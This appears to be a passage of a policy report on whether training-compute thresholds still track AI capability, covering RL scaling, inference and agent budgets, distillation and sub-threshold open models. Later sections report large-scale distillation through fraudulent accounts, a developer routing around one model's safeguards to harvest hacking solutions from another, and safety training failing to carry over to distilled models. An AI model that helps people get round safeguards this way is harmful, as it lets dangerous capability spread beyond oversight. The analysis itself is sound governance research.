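Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months. The table assumes that RL compute starts at 1% of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, while pretraining compute stays the same.

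| Month | RL compute as a share of pretraining | Total, where pretraining alone is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.01 |
| 4 | 10% | 1.10 |
| 8 | 100% | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1,000% | 11.00 |

In the first eight months, RL compute grows a hundredfold while total training compute doubles. In the next four months, RL compute grows another tenfold, which raises the total 5.5 times. Epoch AI concluded that RL compute couldn't keep growing at this rate for much more than a year, and that the training compute of leading models would then probably start rising again. It expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

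But even a one-time gain permanently changes the level of capability that a fixed threshold corresponds to. If RL cut the compute needed to reach a capability tenfold and then stopped improving, a threshold set beforehand would remain ten times too high for that capability. Total training compute would track new progress better, but 10^26 operations would still not correspond to the same level of capability as in 2023.

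In July 2025, xAI said it had run RL for Grok 4 at the scale of pretraining. On the public ECI, Grok 3 scores 138.7 and Grok 4 scores 147.4, a compute-equivalent gain of about 9x. If RL doubled the total compute, that doubling would still not account for most of the gain. The comparison is loose, because xAI may have changed other things between the two models.

Whether the gains continue depends partly on how they scale. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that they follow an S-shaped curve:

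gain = maximum gain / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the RL compute, C_mid is the amount that gives half the maximum gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, ten times C_mid gives 91% of the maximum gain and a hundred times gives 99%. The first tenfold increase beyond C_mid therefore adds 41% of the maximum gain, and the second adds only 8%.

This would support the idea of a one-time boost, but the ceiling applies to one pretrained model, one training method and one set of tasks, and a developer can change any of them. These studies also measure success rates, which can't exceed 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually even if the underlying ability keeps improving.

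A later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), is less clear about the ceiling. An S-shaped curve and a straight line, each plotted against the logarithm of compute, both fitted its training runs well. The straight line has no ceiling, so the runs were too short to show whether one was close. Each training step also took more chip time as the model's attempts grew longer. Wei and colleagues describe the same effect in tasks where a model uses software tools over many steps. RL's share of compute could therefore rise even if developers don't add training steps.

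Anthropic's 2026 models give some evidence against a single jump. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5 had a loss of 0.250 and scored 169.9 on Anthropic's index, while Fable 5.1, two months later, had a loss of 0.248 and scored 174.6. An internal model from August had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8. Opus 5.5 scored higher than the August model, at 177.4, despite its higher loss of 0.243. The model with better pretraining still didn't always score higher, long after the first reasoning models. Kaplan's figures don't separate RL from other improvements after pretraining.

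Figures for each leading model's RL compute and total compute would be the best evidence on whether the proxy has recovered. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate their compute, which could eventually help.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the American threshold, even counting RL and other post-training. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more.

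## What happens when compute is spent at run time instead of in training?

Part of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from computation at run time, because the training teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning. Whoever runs the model decides how much run-time computation to use. More of it can improve the results without changing the model's parameters or adding to its training compute.

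The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, so that it can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again. A user can also run the model many times on one problem and keep the best result. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model solves a problem 2% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. This estimate is optimistic, because attempts by the same model tend to fail for the same reasons. The user also needs some way to recognise a successful attempt, such as a program that tests code.

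An agent is a model that works in a loop, using tools, reading the results and deciding what to do next. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o3 does much better with tools than without them, although its training compute is the same either way. An agent can work for hours, and several can divide up a job. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

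### The arithmetic of one task and of many

Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 operations by the 6ND formula, just under the European threshold. Running it would take 2 × 10^11 operations per token by the 2N formula. The table shows the totals for different uses.

| Use | Tokens | Operations | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|---|
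| A short answer | 1,000 | 2 × 10^14 | 1 part in 45 billion |
| An answer after long reasoning | 100,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 1 part in 450 million |
| One long agent task | 50 million | 10^19 | 1 part in 900,000 |
| 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at 50 tokens a second each | 160 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 1 part in 280 |
| A million long agent tasks | 50 trillion | 10^25 | 1.1 times as much |

The fourth row uses the number of agents and hours from the Navier–Stokes work, but the model size and speed are assumptions, so it isn't an estimate of what OpenAI used. The formula also leaves out the extra compute needed for very long texts. With these assumptions, the team of agents uses about 160 million times as much compute as the short answer, but still less than 1% of the training compute. In a large deployment, however, a million long tasks would take more operations than training did.

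Training totals leave out run-time compute because the laws count operations that help to produce a model, and running a finished model doesn't change its parameters. Much of this use also happens long after the developer has calculated the total, sometimes on other people's chips. If the model is open-weight, the developer may never learn how much compute people use to run it. The main exception is compute used to generate private synthetic data, which the European guidelines count towards the total of the model trained on that data.

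### How the budget changes measured capability

The best evidence on agents comes from *More compute, more capability* (2026), a study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Evaluators usually stop an agent once it has used a fixed number of tokens. AISI raised that limit step by step on tests of hacking, programming, mathematics, academic knowledge and health care, and recorded how the results changed.

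In AISI's set of short hacking exercises, models needed a budget of at least 10 million tokens to solve about 8% of the tasks, and some took 50 million. On programming tests, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%. AISI also has a simulated network attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

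The researchers then estimated models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human takes. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. So with 20 times more inference compute, the models could complete tasks about seven times longer. In Ho and colleagues' fit, described earlier, ten times more training compute corresponds to tasks about four times longer. By that measure, the larger token budget had about the same effect as 25 times more training compute. The comparison is loose because their fit uses other tasks and a different success rate.

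Time horizons can mislead, because longer tasks aren't always harder for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 software tasks. Difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes, but it rose steadily beyond that. If hacking tasks behave like software tasks, the gain from 2 to 14 hours falls in the range where longer tasks are harder.

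Newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so progress looks faster when measured at a large budget. Among models from the past year, the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier found that horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller budget. The same ratio would imply a doubling time of about 3 months at 50 million tokens, though the two estimates cover different periods.

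AISI also found that tasks that take people longer need more tokens, even in the most efficient successful run. The fitted exponent was between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task ten times longer needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens. The institute's round figures, thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one, rise much faster and are best read as illustrations. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a regulator who tested a model under a low limit could conclude that it was harmless when an attacker who let it run longer would find that it wasn't.

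### Ord's argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that spending compute at run time would cause problems for compute thresholds. The paper appeared in February 2025, soon after the first reasoning models, and Ord published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, that October.

A threshold assigns one number to each model, but Ord argues that a model no longer has one level of capability, because what it can do depends on how much compute its user gives it. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program mentioned earlier, is an extreme example. Without searching ahead, the trained network had an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 3,055, which is about professional level. With search, which calls the same network thousands of times, its rating was 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, the network without search would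 score about one point in 200,000 games against the network with search.

Ord suggests that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its user spent 10,000 times more inference compute. The smaller model would be below both legal thresholds but match a model well above them. Nobody could afford that for every question, but a person who wants to misuse a model, such as Ord's example of someone looking for a way to obtain a biological weapon, may need high performance on only a few. Larger inference budgets therefore increase the number of models such a person could use.

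Ord's two versions differ in how strongly they state the threat to training-compute thresholds. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) quotes Ord as saying that inference scaling could "derail" governance by these thresholds. By October, Ord wrote that it would "potentially undermine" them, but that governments shouldn't necessarily abandon them. Models with a lot of training compute benefit from inference too, so the most capable models will probably still be those with large training runs. He also noted that the European code of practice for the most advanced models requires developers to take inference compute into account, though this requirement covers only models that the law has already singled out.

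If every model gained equally from extra inference, training compute would still rank models correctly by capability. But a fixed threshold would correspond to a higher level of capability over time, because a model trained with 10^25 operations could do more as people became able to afford more inference.

### How far inference can replace training

Ord's example depends on the exchange rate between the two kinds of compute. A simple way to express it is:

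increase in inference compute = (reduction in training compute)^e

If e is 1, a developer who cuts training compute tenfold needs ten times more inference to make up for it, and if e is 2, a hundred times more. In the best-known estimate, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) expected a tenfold saving in training to require between 10 and 100 times more inference, which puts e between 1 and 2. They warned that the rate varies a lot between techniques and subjects. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce training compute by about a factor of ten.

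Ruiloba Portilla tested this against public results in August 2026, during a fellowship at MIRI, an institute that has proposed banning training runs above 10^24 operations. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they used on a test, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to reach 70%, while those trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million, about 14 times as many. That gives an exponent e of 1.16, but Ruiloba Portilla reports 1.4, which would mean 25 times as many.

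A model with a tenth of the training compute is usually smaller, however, so it needs fewer operations per token. By Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe it would have about a third as many parameters, and generating 14 times more tokens would take only 4 or 5 times more operations. The two groups of models also differed in age and in how much reasoning training they had received, and most of the compute figures for closed models are estimates. This evidence is decent support for an exchange rate near Villalobos and Atkinson's range, but it is too weak to choose a value within it.

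In Ord's example, extra inference compute has to make up for a thousandfold difference in training compute. That would take about 3,000 times more inference compute if e is 1.16, about 16,000 times more if it is 1.4, and a million times more if it is 2. His figure of 10,000 is plausible if the exchange rate holds over that large a difference, which is doubtful. Epoch AI says that the trade usually works only within a few orders of magnitude, after which each further saving in training compute takes more and more inference compute. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores levelled off as token use grew, and models with more training compute did better at any given budget.

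It looks much safer to assume that run-time compute can substitute for a ten- or thirtyfold increase in training compute, and even that would span the gap between the European and American thresholds.

### Where extra inference stops helping

Extra computation helps most when the model can find out whether its work is right. An agent writing an exploit can run it, see it fail and try something else. AISI found that every model stopped improving within its usual budget on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions. It suggests that gains are weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or unreliable. Ord also expects the largest gains on problems with checkable answers and on tasks that take people a long time and require methodical work.

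Spending compute at run time, like reinforcement learning, needs quick feedback, so it helps more with hacking than with laboratory biology. More reasoning also won't supply a fact the model never learned, unless the model can look it up.

Small models seem to benefit least from extra run-time compute on hard problems. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had used about nine times more training compute. On a difficult test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more. If this pattern is general, run-time compute is a poor substitute for training compute on the hard tasks that concern regulators. But the comparison covers only two models at two settings each, which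 is too little to establish that.

The point at which extra tokens stop helping has also been rising. On most of the tests Ruiloba Portilla examined, the best-scoring models of each half-year used more tokens than their predecessors. Ord notes that o3 could make use of 10,000 times more compute than o1-mini, OpenAI's smallest reasoning model. The most that inference can add therefore depends partly on methods that add little to total training compute.

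### Does the cost keep dangerous capability in few hands?

One might reply to Ord that if the highest capability requires enormous amounts of inference, only governments and large companies will be able to afford it, and regulators already know who they are. Some of Ord's own remarks support this reply. He told 80,000 Hours that the era in which everybody had access to the same model was over, since OpenAI was introducing a tier that cost ten times more. He also argues that stealing a model becomes less attractive if the thief still has to pay to run it at scale.

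According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), reasoning models cost 10 to 80 times more per token than other models and also used more tokens, which favoured well-resourced organisations. But within two quarters, after DeepSeek released R1, their price per token fell from 83 times that of an ordinary model to about half.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates how fast such costs fall in general. It tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and finds that the cost fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on the graduate-level science test cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest for new capabilities, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

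A person who can't afford a task today can afford it after

years = ln(cost / budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost)

The table applies this to two tasks, one that costs 20 times too much (the increase in AISI's comparison) and one that costs 10,000 times too much (the increase in Ord's example).

| Yearly fall in cost | 20 times too expensive | 10,000 times too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 1.2 years | 3.6 years |
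| 10-fold | 1.3 years | 4.0 years |
| 5-fold | 1.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.7-fold | 5.9 years | 18 years |

The second and third rows give the range that *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found for the price of a given level of performance. The last row comes from the much more pessimistic *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which estimated that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with no fall in the last six months. Its data didn't establish any decline in the price per completed task.

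These results conflict less than they seem to, because Zhu measured list prices across the whole market, while Roodman and Bye looked for the cheapest model that reached each score. Someone short of money would also look for the cheapest model, so Roodman and Bye's figure is more relevant here. But it comes from exam questions and games, and nobody has shown that the cost of a long hacking task falls as fast.

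The reply holds for the highest capability available at any given moment, since rich actors can always buy more inference than others. But a law against catastrophic harm is meant to guard against a fixed level of danger, and by most of these estimates, reaching a given level becomes many times cheaper within two years.

Run-time compute may already be cheap for some tasks. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed for training, the 10^19 operations of one long agent task would cost about $7. Chips run less efficiently during inference and sellers add a margin, but an ordinary criminal could afford even a hundred times that amount.

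A heavy user of inference may also go unnoticed. A large training run needs many chips working closely together, while inference can be spread over many data centres. Ord expects this to weaken both data-centre monitoring and know-your-customer rules for cloud companies. A company that sells access to its own model can watch for suspicious requests, but if somebody runs an open model on rented chips, the rental company sees only that the chips are in use.

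## Can a small model inherit the capability of a large one?

Extra run-time compute can get more out of a small model without changing it. Distillation instead trains the small model, called the student, on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. The student can pick up much of the skill that the teacher gained in a bigger training run, with very little additional training compute. How much it picks up depends on the skill and on how good the student already was.

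### Two ways to train a student

Before each new token, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Ordinary pretraining only tells the model which token actually came next. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities:

distillation loss = −τ² × Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

The sum runs over every token a in the vocabulary. p(a) is the teacher's probability for that token and q(a) is the student's. τ is the temperature, which divides both models' raw scores before they become probabilities, so a higher τ gives unlikely tokens more weight. Developers can mix this with the ordinary loss:

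total loss = (1 − λ) × ordinary loss + λ × distillation loss

If the text so far is "The cat sat on the", the teacher might assign probabilities of 60% to "mat", 30% to "floor" and 10% to "roof". If the next word in the training text is "roof", ordinary training pushes the student towards "roof" alone. Distillation also shows the student that "mat" is more likely and "floor" is plausible. If the student gives these words 40%, 40% and 20%, its distillation loss at τ = 1 is 0.99, compared with 0.90 if it matched the teacher exactly. Each token carries more information and less noise, so the student can learn from fewer tokens.

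DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta used a similar method to train the smaller Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth.

To train a student to match the teacher's probabilities, a developer needs access to those probabilities, which companies with closed models rarely give out in full. The other form of distillation needs only text. The teacher generates answers, often with its reasoning, and the developer fine-tunes the student on them with the ordinary loss. Anyone who can buy access to a model can do this, whether or not the terms of service allow it.

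Training on a teacher model's reasoning text saves compute because the teacher has already searched for the solution. If a student model with N parameters solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts of 5,000 tokens each, generating enough attempts to find one solution takes about 10^7 × N operations. Training on a ready-made solution of the same length takes 3 × 10^4 × N operations, over 300 times fewer.

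### DeepSeek-R1's students

DeepSeek distilled R1 into six open models from Alibaba and Meta. *DeepSeek-R1* describes 804,745 training examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in all. About three quarters were reasoning examples, for which DeepSeek sampled several solutions and kept the correct ones. DeepSeek trained the student models on the data for two or three passes, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. Training the 32-billion-parameter student took about 2 × 10^21 operations by the 6ND formula.

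The table gives scores on competition mathematics (AIME 2024), graduate-level science (GPQA) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The last column is an estimate of total training compute, including the student's original pretraining. It assumes 18 trillion training tokens for Alibaba's Qwen models and 15 trillion for Meta's Llama models, roughly what the companies reported. It leaves out some extra mathematics training that the two smallest models received.

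| Model | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Total compute, in units of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% | 3.4 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% | 6.3 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% | 53.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% | 0.8 |
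| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% | 0.2 |
| Qwen, 32 billion, RL without distillation | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 3.5, plus the RL |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 49.9% | 32.9% | Undisclosed |

Distillation added less than 0.1% to the 32-billion-parameter student's compute, and it worked much better than applying RL directly. When DeepSeek instead gave the same pretrained Qwen model more than 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 47% in mathematics, compared with 72.6% for the distilled version. DeepSeek's early attempts at RL on still smaller models brought no meaningful gain on AIME.

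However, the larger students are smaller than R1 only in their number of parameters. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter student took about as much total training compute as R1, and the Llama student took almost twice as much. The 14-billion-parameter student is better evidence that a smaller run can inherit a larger run's capability, because it took less than half of R1's compute and reached 81–87% of R1's scores. The 7-billion-parameter student took about a quarter of R1's compute and reached about 70% of its scores in mathematics and science, but only 57% in programming. These reductions in compute are useful, but far smaller than the thousandfold reduction that the distillation step's compute alone might suggest.

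### From imitating style to imitating reasoning

A few years ago, many researchers thought this kind of copying was largely superficial. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the resulting models' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. The models reproduced ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, but on tests of facts and programming they hardly closed the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the copied data covered heavily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that developers would gain more by building better base models.

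Muennighoff and colleagues got a very different result two years later, in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*. They chose 1,000 questions for their quality, difficulty and variety, collected reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models, and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7% to 50%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples raised it only to 53.3%, one more problem out of 30.

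The copied text now included the steps that led to an answer, and the student models had improved too. The largest model in the 2023 study took about 8 × 10^22 operations to pretrain, and the Qwen model took over 40 times more. A thousand examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the Qwen model must already have had most of the knowledge and learned mainly to reason at length. In that sense, the 2023 advice about base models was right.

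Distillation can also give the student abilities it lacked. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by the share of problems each solved at least once in k attempts. If training only makes a model more reliable, the base model should catch up when both get many attempts. The version distilled from R1 solved clearly more problems than the base model at every k tested. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning (RL) can't extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base, while distillation from a stronger teacher can. The RL runs it examined were small by current standards, so the conclusion about distillation is safer than the one about RL.

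### When distillation saves no compute

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied distillation in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss. The teacher's size and training data affected the student only through the teacher's own loss, so two teachers with equal loss produced equally good students even if one was much larger.

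A better teacher didn't always produce a better student. Once the teacher improved beyond a certain point, the student could no longer match its predictions, and the student's loss got worse. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap and attribute it to a difference in how well the two models can learn, which depends only partly on size.

With the usual approximations, the full compute bill has three terms:

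total ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

N_S and N_T are the parameter counts of the student and the teacher, and D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens each is trained on. The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for running the teacher to produce probabilities for the student's text, and the last is for training the teacher.

Take a teacher with 500 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, and a student with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

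| Part of the bill | Operations |
|---|---|
| Training the student | 3 × 10^24 |
| Producing the teacher's probabilities | 1 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10^26 |

The teacher's training run is above both legal thresholds. The student's own run used one-fortieth as much compute and falls below both. How a law classifies the student therefore depends on whether it counts any of the teacher's compute.

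Busbridge and colleagues find that a developer that would have to train a teacher for just one student does better to use the whole budget to train the student in the ordinary way. Distillation saves compute only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, such as serving customers or training several students. Even then, ordinary training catches up once the student has enough data and compute. That point comes later for larger students.

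Distillation reduces the compute that the next developer needs to reach a capability, but not the compute needed to reach it for the first time. The study measured loss on web text with fairly small models, and nobody has published a comparable scaling law for reasoning text from today's best models.

### The disputes over copying

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) notes that leading companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The disputes are about copying a competitor's model without permission. In the same statement, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

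The reported scale then grew quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further campaigns to seven Chinese developers. It counts over 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July, and over 23 million by Moonshot. It says Alibaba used the material to train three generations of its Qwen models.

OpenAI has made similar complaints. White House AI adviser David Sacks said as early as January 2025 that there was "substantial evidence" of DeepSeek distilling OpenAI's models (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, which names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. China warned of "countermeasures" if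 the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

The agencies say that DeepSeek used copied material to train both V3 and R1. *DeepSeek-R1* says instead that DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books. It concedes that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly, but says that DeepSeek didn't include such text on purpose. Either way, the 3.4 × 10^24 operations in the table leave out some of the compute behind R1's abilities.

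Training on the copied text would add little to the copier's own compute total. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American think tank CNAS, cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that the 16 million exchanges came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. That is at least 35 times as much text as DeepSeek used for R1's students. Yet training a model the size of V3 on all 400 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10^22 operations, less than 3% of V3's pretraining compute. The European guidelines would also count the compute used to generate private synthetic text, but a company copying a closed model could only guess that figure because it doesn't know how many parameters the teacher has.

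It is harder to establish how much the copying helps. CNAS thinks it helps a lot, partly because competitive companies wouldn't otherwise spend so much on it. But it acknowledges that measuring this directly would mean training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Lambert is more sceptical. In his Interconnects newsletter article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he describes the benefits as "very jagged", with massive gains where a developer lacks its own training methods for a skill. He thinks most of the copying is fairly mundane processing of existing data.

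Companies can make copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by about 90–99%. These defences do less to stop the resale of conversations that other services have recorded, which Martindale calls an elusive route. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such material.

### Does dangerous capability transfer?

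High scores on a few tests don't establish that a student model has its teacher's broader ability. The smallest student model trained from R1 outscored GPT-4o in mathematics, 28.9% to 9.3%, but scored lower in science and programming. Small models can store only a limited number of facts, so a skill with a general method, such as solving equations, probably transfers more easily than broad knowledge. By that reasoning, hacking should transfer better than expertise in virology.

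The most worrying evidence comes from Anthropic's own experiments. Anthropic reports that a model trained on a frontier model's outputs can help people achieve dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking, even if those outputs contain little about either, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no scores or experimental details, and it has a commercial interest in stopping such training. The claim is still plausible because abilities are closely correlated across models.

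A developer can also deliberately copy a dangerous skill from another model. According to Anthropic, before releasing GLM 5.3 the Chinese company Zhipu built hacking exercises from public records of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's best model. Zhipu tried Claude Fable first, but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results. Refusals by the model being copied can therefore limit what the new model learns, at least while no equally capable model refuses less.

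Some evidence suggests that copied models can perform well outside public benchmarks. A White House memorandum in April 2026 said that copied models "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks". The blog post *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* disputes that the comparable performance is limited to select benchmarks. It reports that GLM 5.1, an earlier Zhipu model allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, beat Opus on a set of ten private exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws. Ten exercises is a small sample, and nobody outside Zhipu knows how much of that skill came from copying.

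### The effect on the proxy

A capability that first required a training run above a legal threshold can reappear in a model trained below it through distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. The smaller model's training compute is low because it doesn't include the compute that another company, or another department of the same company, used to develop the capability. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate of algorithmic progress, and a regulator who estimates capability from training compute would need to make a similar exception.

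The threshold still applies to the large teacher model, which has to be trained first. A regulator who examines the teacher can learn what its students may soon be able to do. How soon depends on how long other developers take to catch up. The student also needs a good base model, which sets a minimum on its total compute. However, open-weight models let a developer start from a base that someone else has trained.

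Distillation is less likely to pass on a large model's safety training than its skills. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't transfer to models that other companies distil from it. If the distilled model falls below the compute threshold, the law may not require its developer to add new safeguards.

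## Which capable models were trained below the legal lines?

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented capable model below the European threshold of 10^25 operations. DeepSeek released it in December 2024 with its weights and a detailed technical report. Its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. V3 would exceed the European threshold only if DeepSeek's report had left out about two thirds of the compute, far more than the 30% error the European Commission tolerates.

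### DeepSeek-V3 against the best models of 2024

The table compares V3 with leading models of the time, using scores from DeepSeek's own reports on V3 and R1.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Graduate-level science | 59.1% | 51.1% | 49.9% | 65.0% | 75.7% |
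| Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 23.3% | 9.3% | 16.0% | 79.2% |
| Fixing real software bugs | 42.0% | 24.5% | 38.8% | 50.8% | 48.9% |
| Short factual questions | 24.9% | 17.1% | 38.2% | 28.4% | 47.0% |

The comparison with Llama is the most useful for judging the proxy, because Meta and DeepSeek both published the numbers needed to calculate training compute. V3 came out five months after Llama and scored higher on all four tests, though it was trained with less than a tenth of the operations. Yet the EU Act presumes that Llama has high-impact capabilities and makes no such presumption about V3.

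However, o1, which OpenAI had released in full earlier that month, beat V3 on every test, and V3 beat Claude only in mathematics. V3 also did worse than GPT-4o on factual questions, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that pretraining compute limits knowledge more than it limits reasoning.

Within about six weeks, DeepSeek closed much of the gap to o1 with R1, which added only a few percent to V3's compute. R1 slightly beat o1 on a hard mathematics test and came within about four points of it on a hard science test. So by January 2025, DeepSeek had roughly matched one of the best released models on both tests with about a third of the compute at which the European presumption begins.

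### Open-weight models since DeepSeek-V3

Other Chinese developers have since published their models' active parameters and training tokens, so anyone can apply the 6ND formula. The science scores below are self-reported. The last column names the first closed model to reach the same score in a single attempt and gives the time since it did.

| Model | Released | Active parameters and tokens | Operations, in units of 10^24 | Science score | Months behind |
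|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion, 14.8 trillion | 3.3 | 59.1% | 6 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June version) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | As V3, plus RL | 3.4 | 71.5% | 4 (o1-preview) |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 22 billion, 36 trillion | 4.8 | 81.1% | 4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 32 billion, 15.5 trillion | 3.0 | 84.5% | 5 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version) |
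| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 40 billion, 28.5 trillion | 6.8 | 86.0% | 8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, June version) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 billion, over 32 trillion | At least 9.4 | 90.1% | 5 (Gemini 3 Pro) |

Except for R1, the figures cover pretraining only. By these figures, every model in the table is below 10^25. Kimi K2 Thinking used slightly less pretraining compute than DeepSeek-V3 but scored 25 points higher in science eleven months later. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time probably explain much of the difference, and pretraining estimates include neither.

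DeepSeek-V4-Pro may exceed the European threshold. Its pretraining alone comes within about 6% of 10^25, and the European guidelines also count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating any private synthetic data, so the published parameter and token counts aren't enough to classify it.

The delays in the table depend heavily on the choice of test. A single test is a crude measure, and developers can prepare their models for a well-known one. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran its own tests on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier, compared with five months based on the model's science score.

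Estimates of the usual delay also vary. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated from its capability index that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The two estimates are compatible because they cover different groups of models and different periods.

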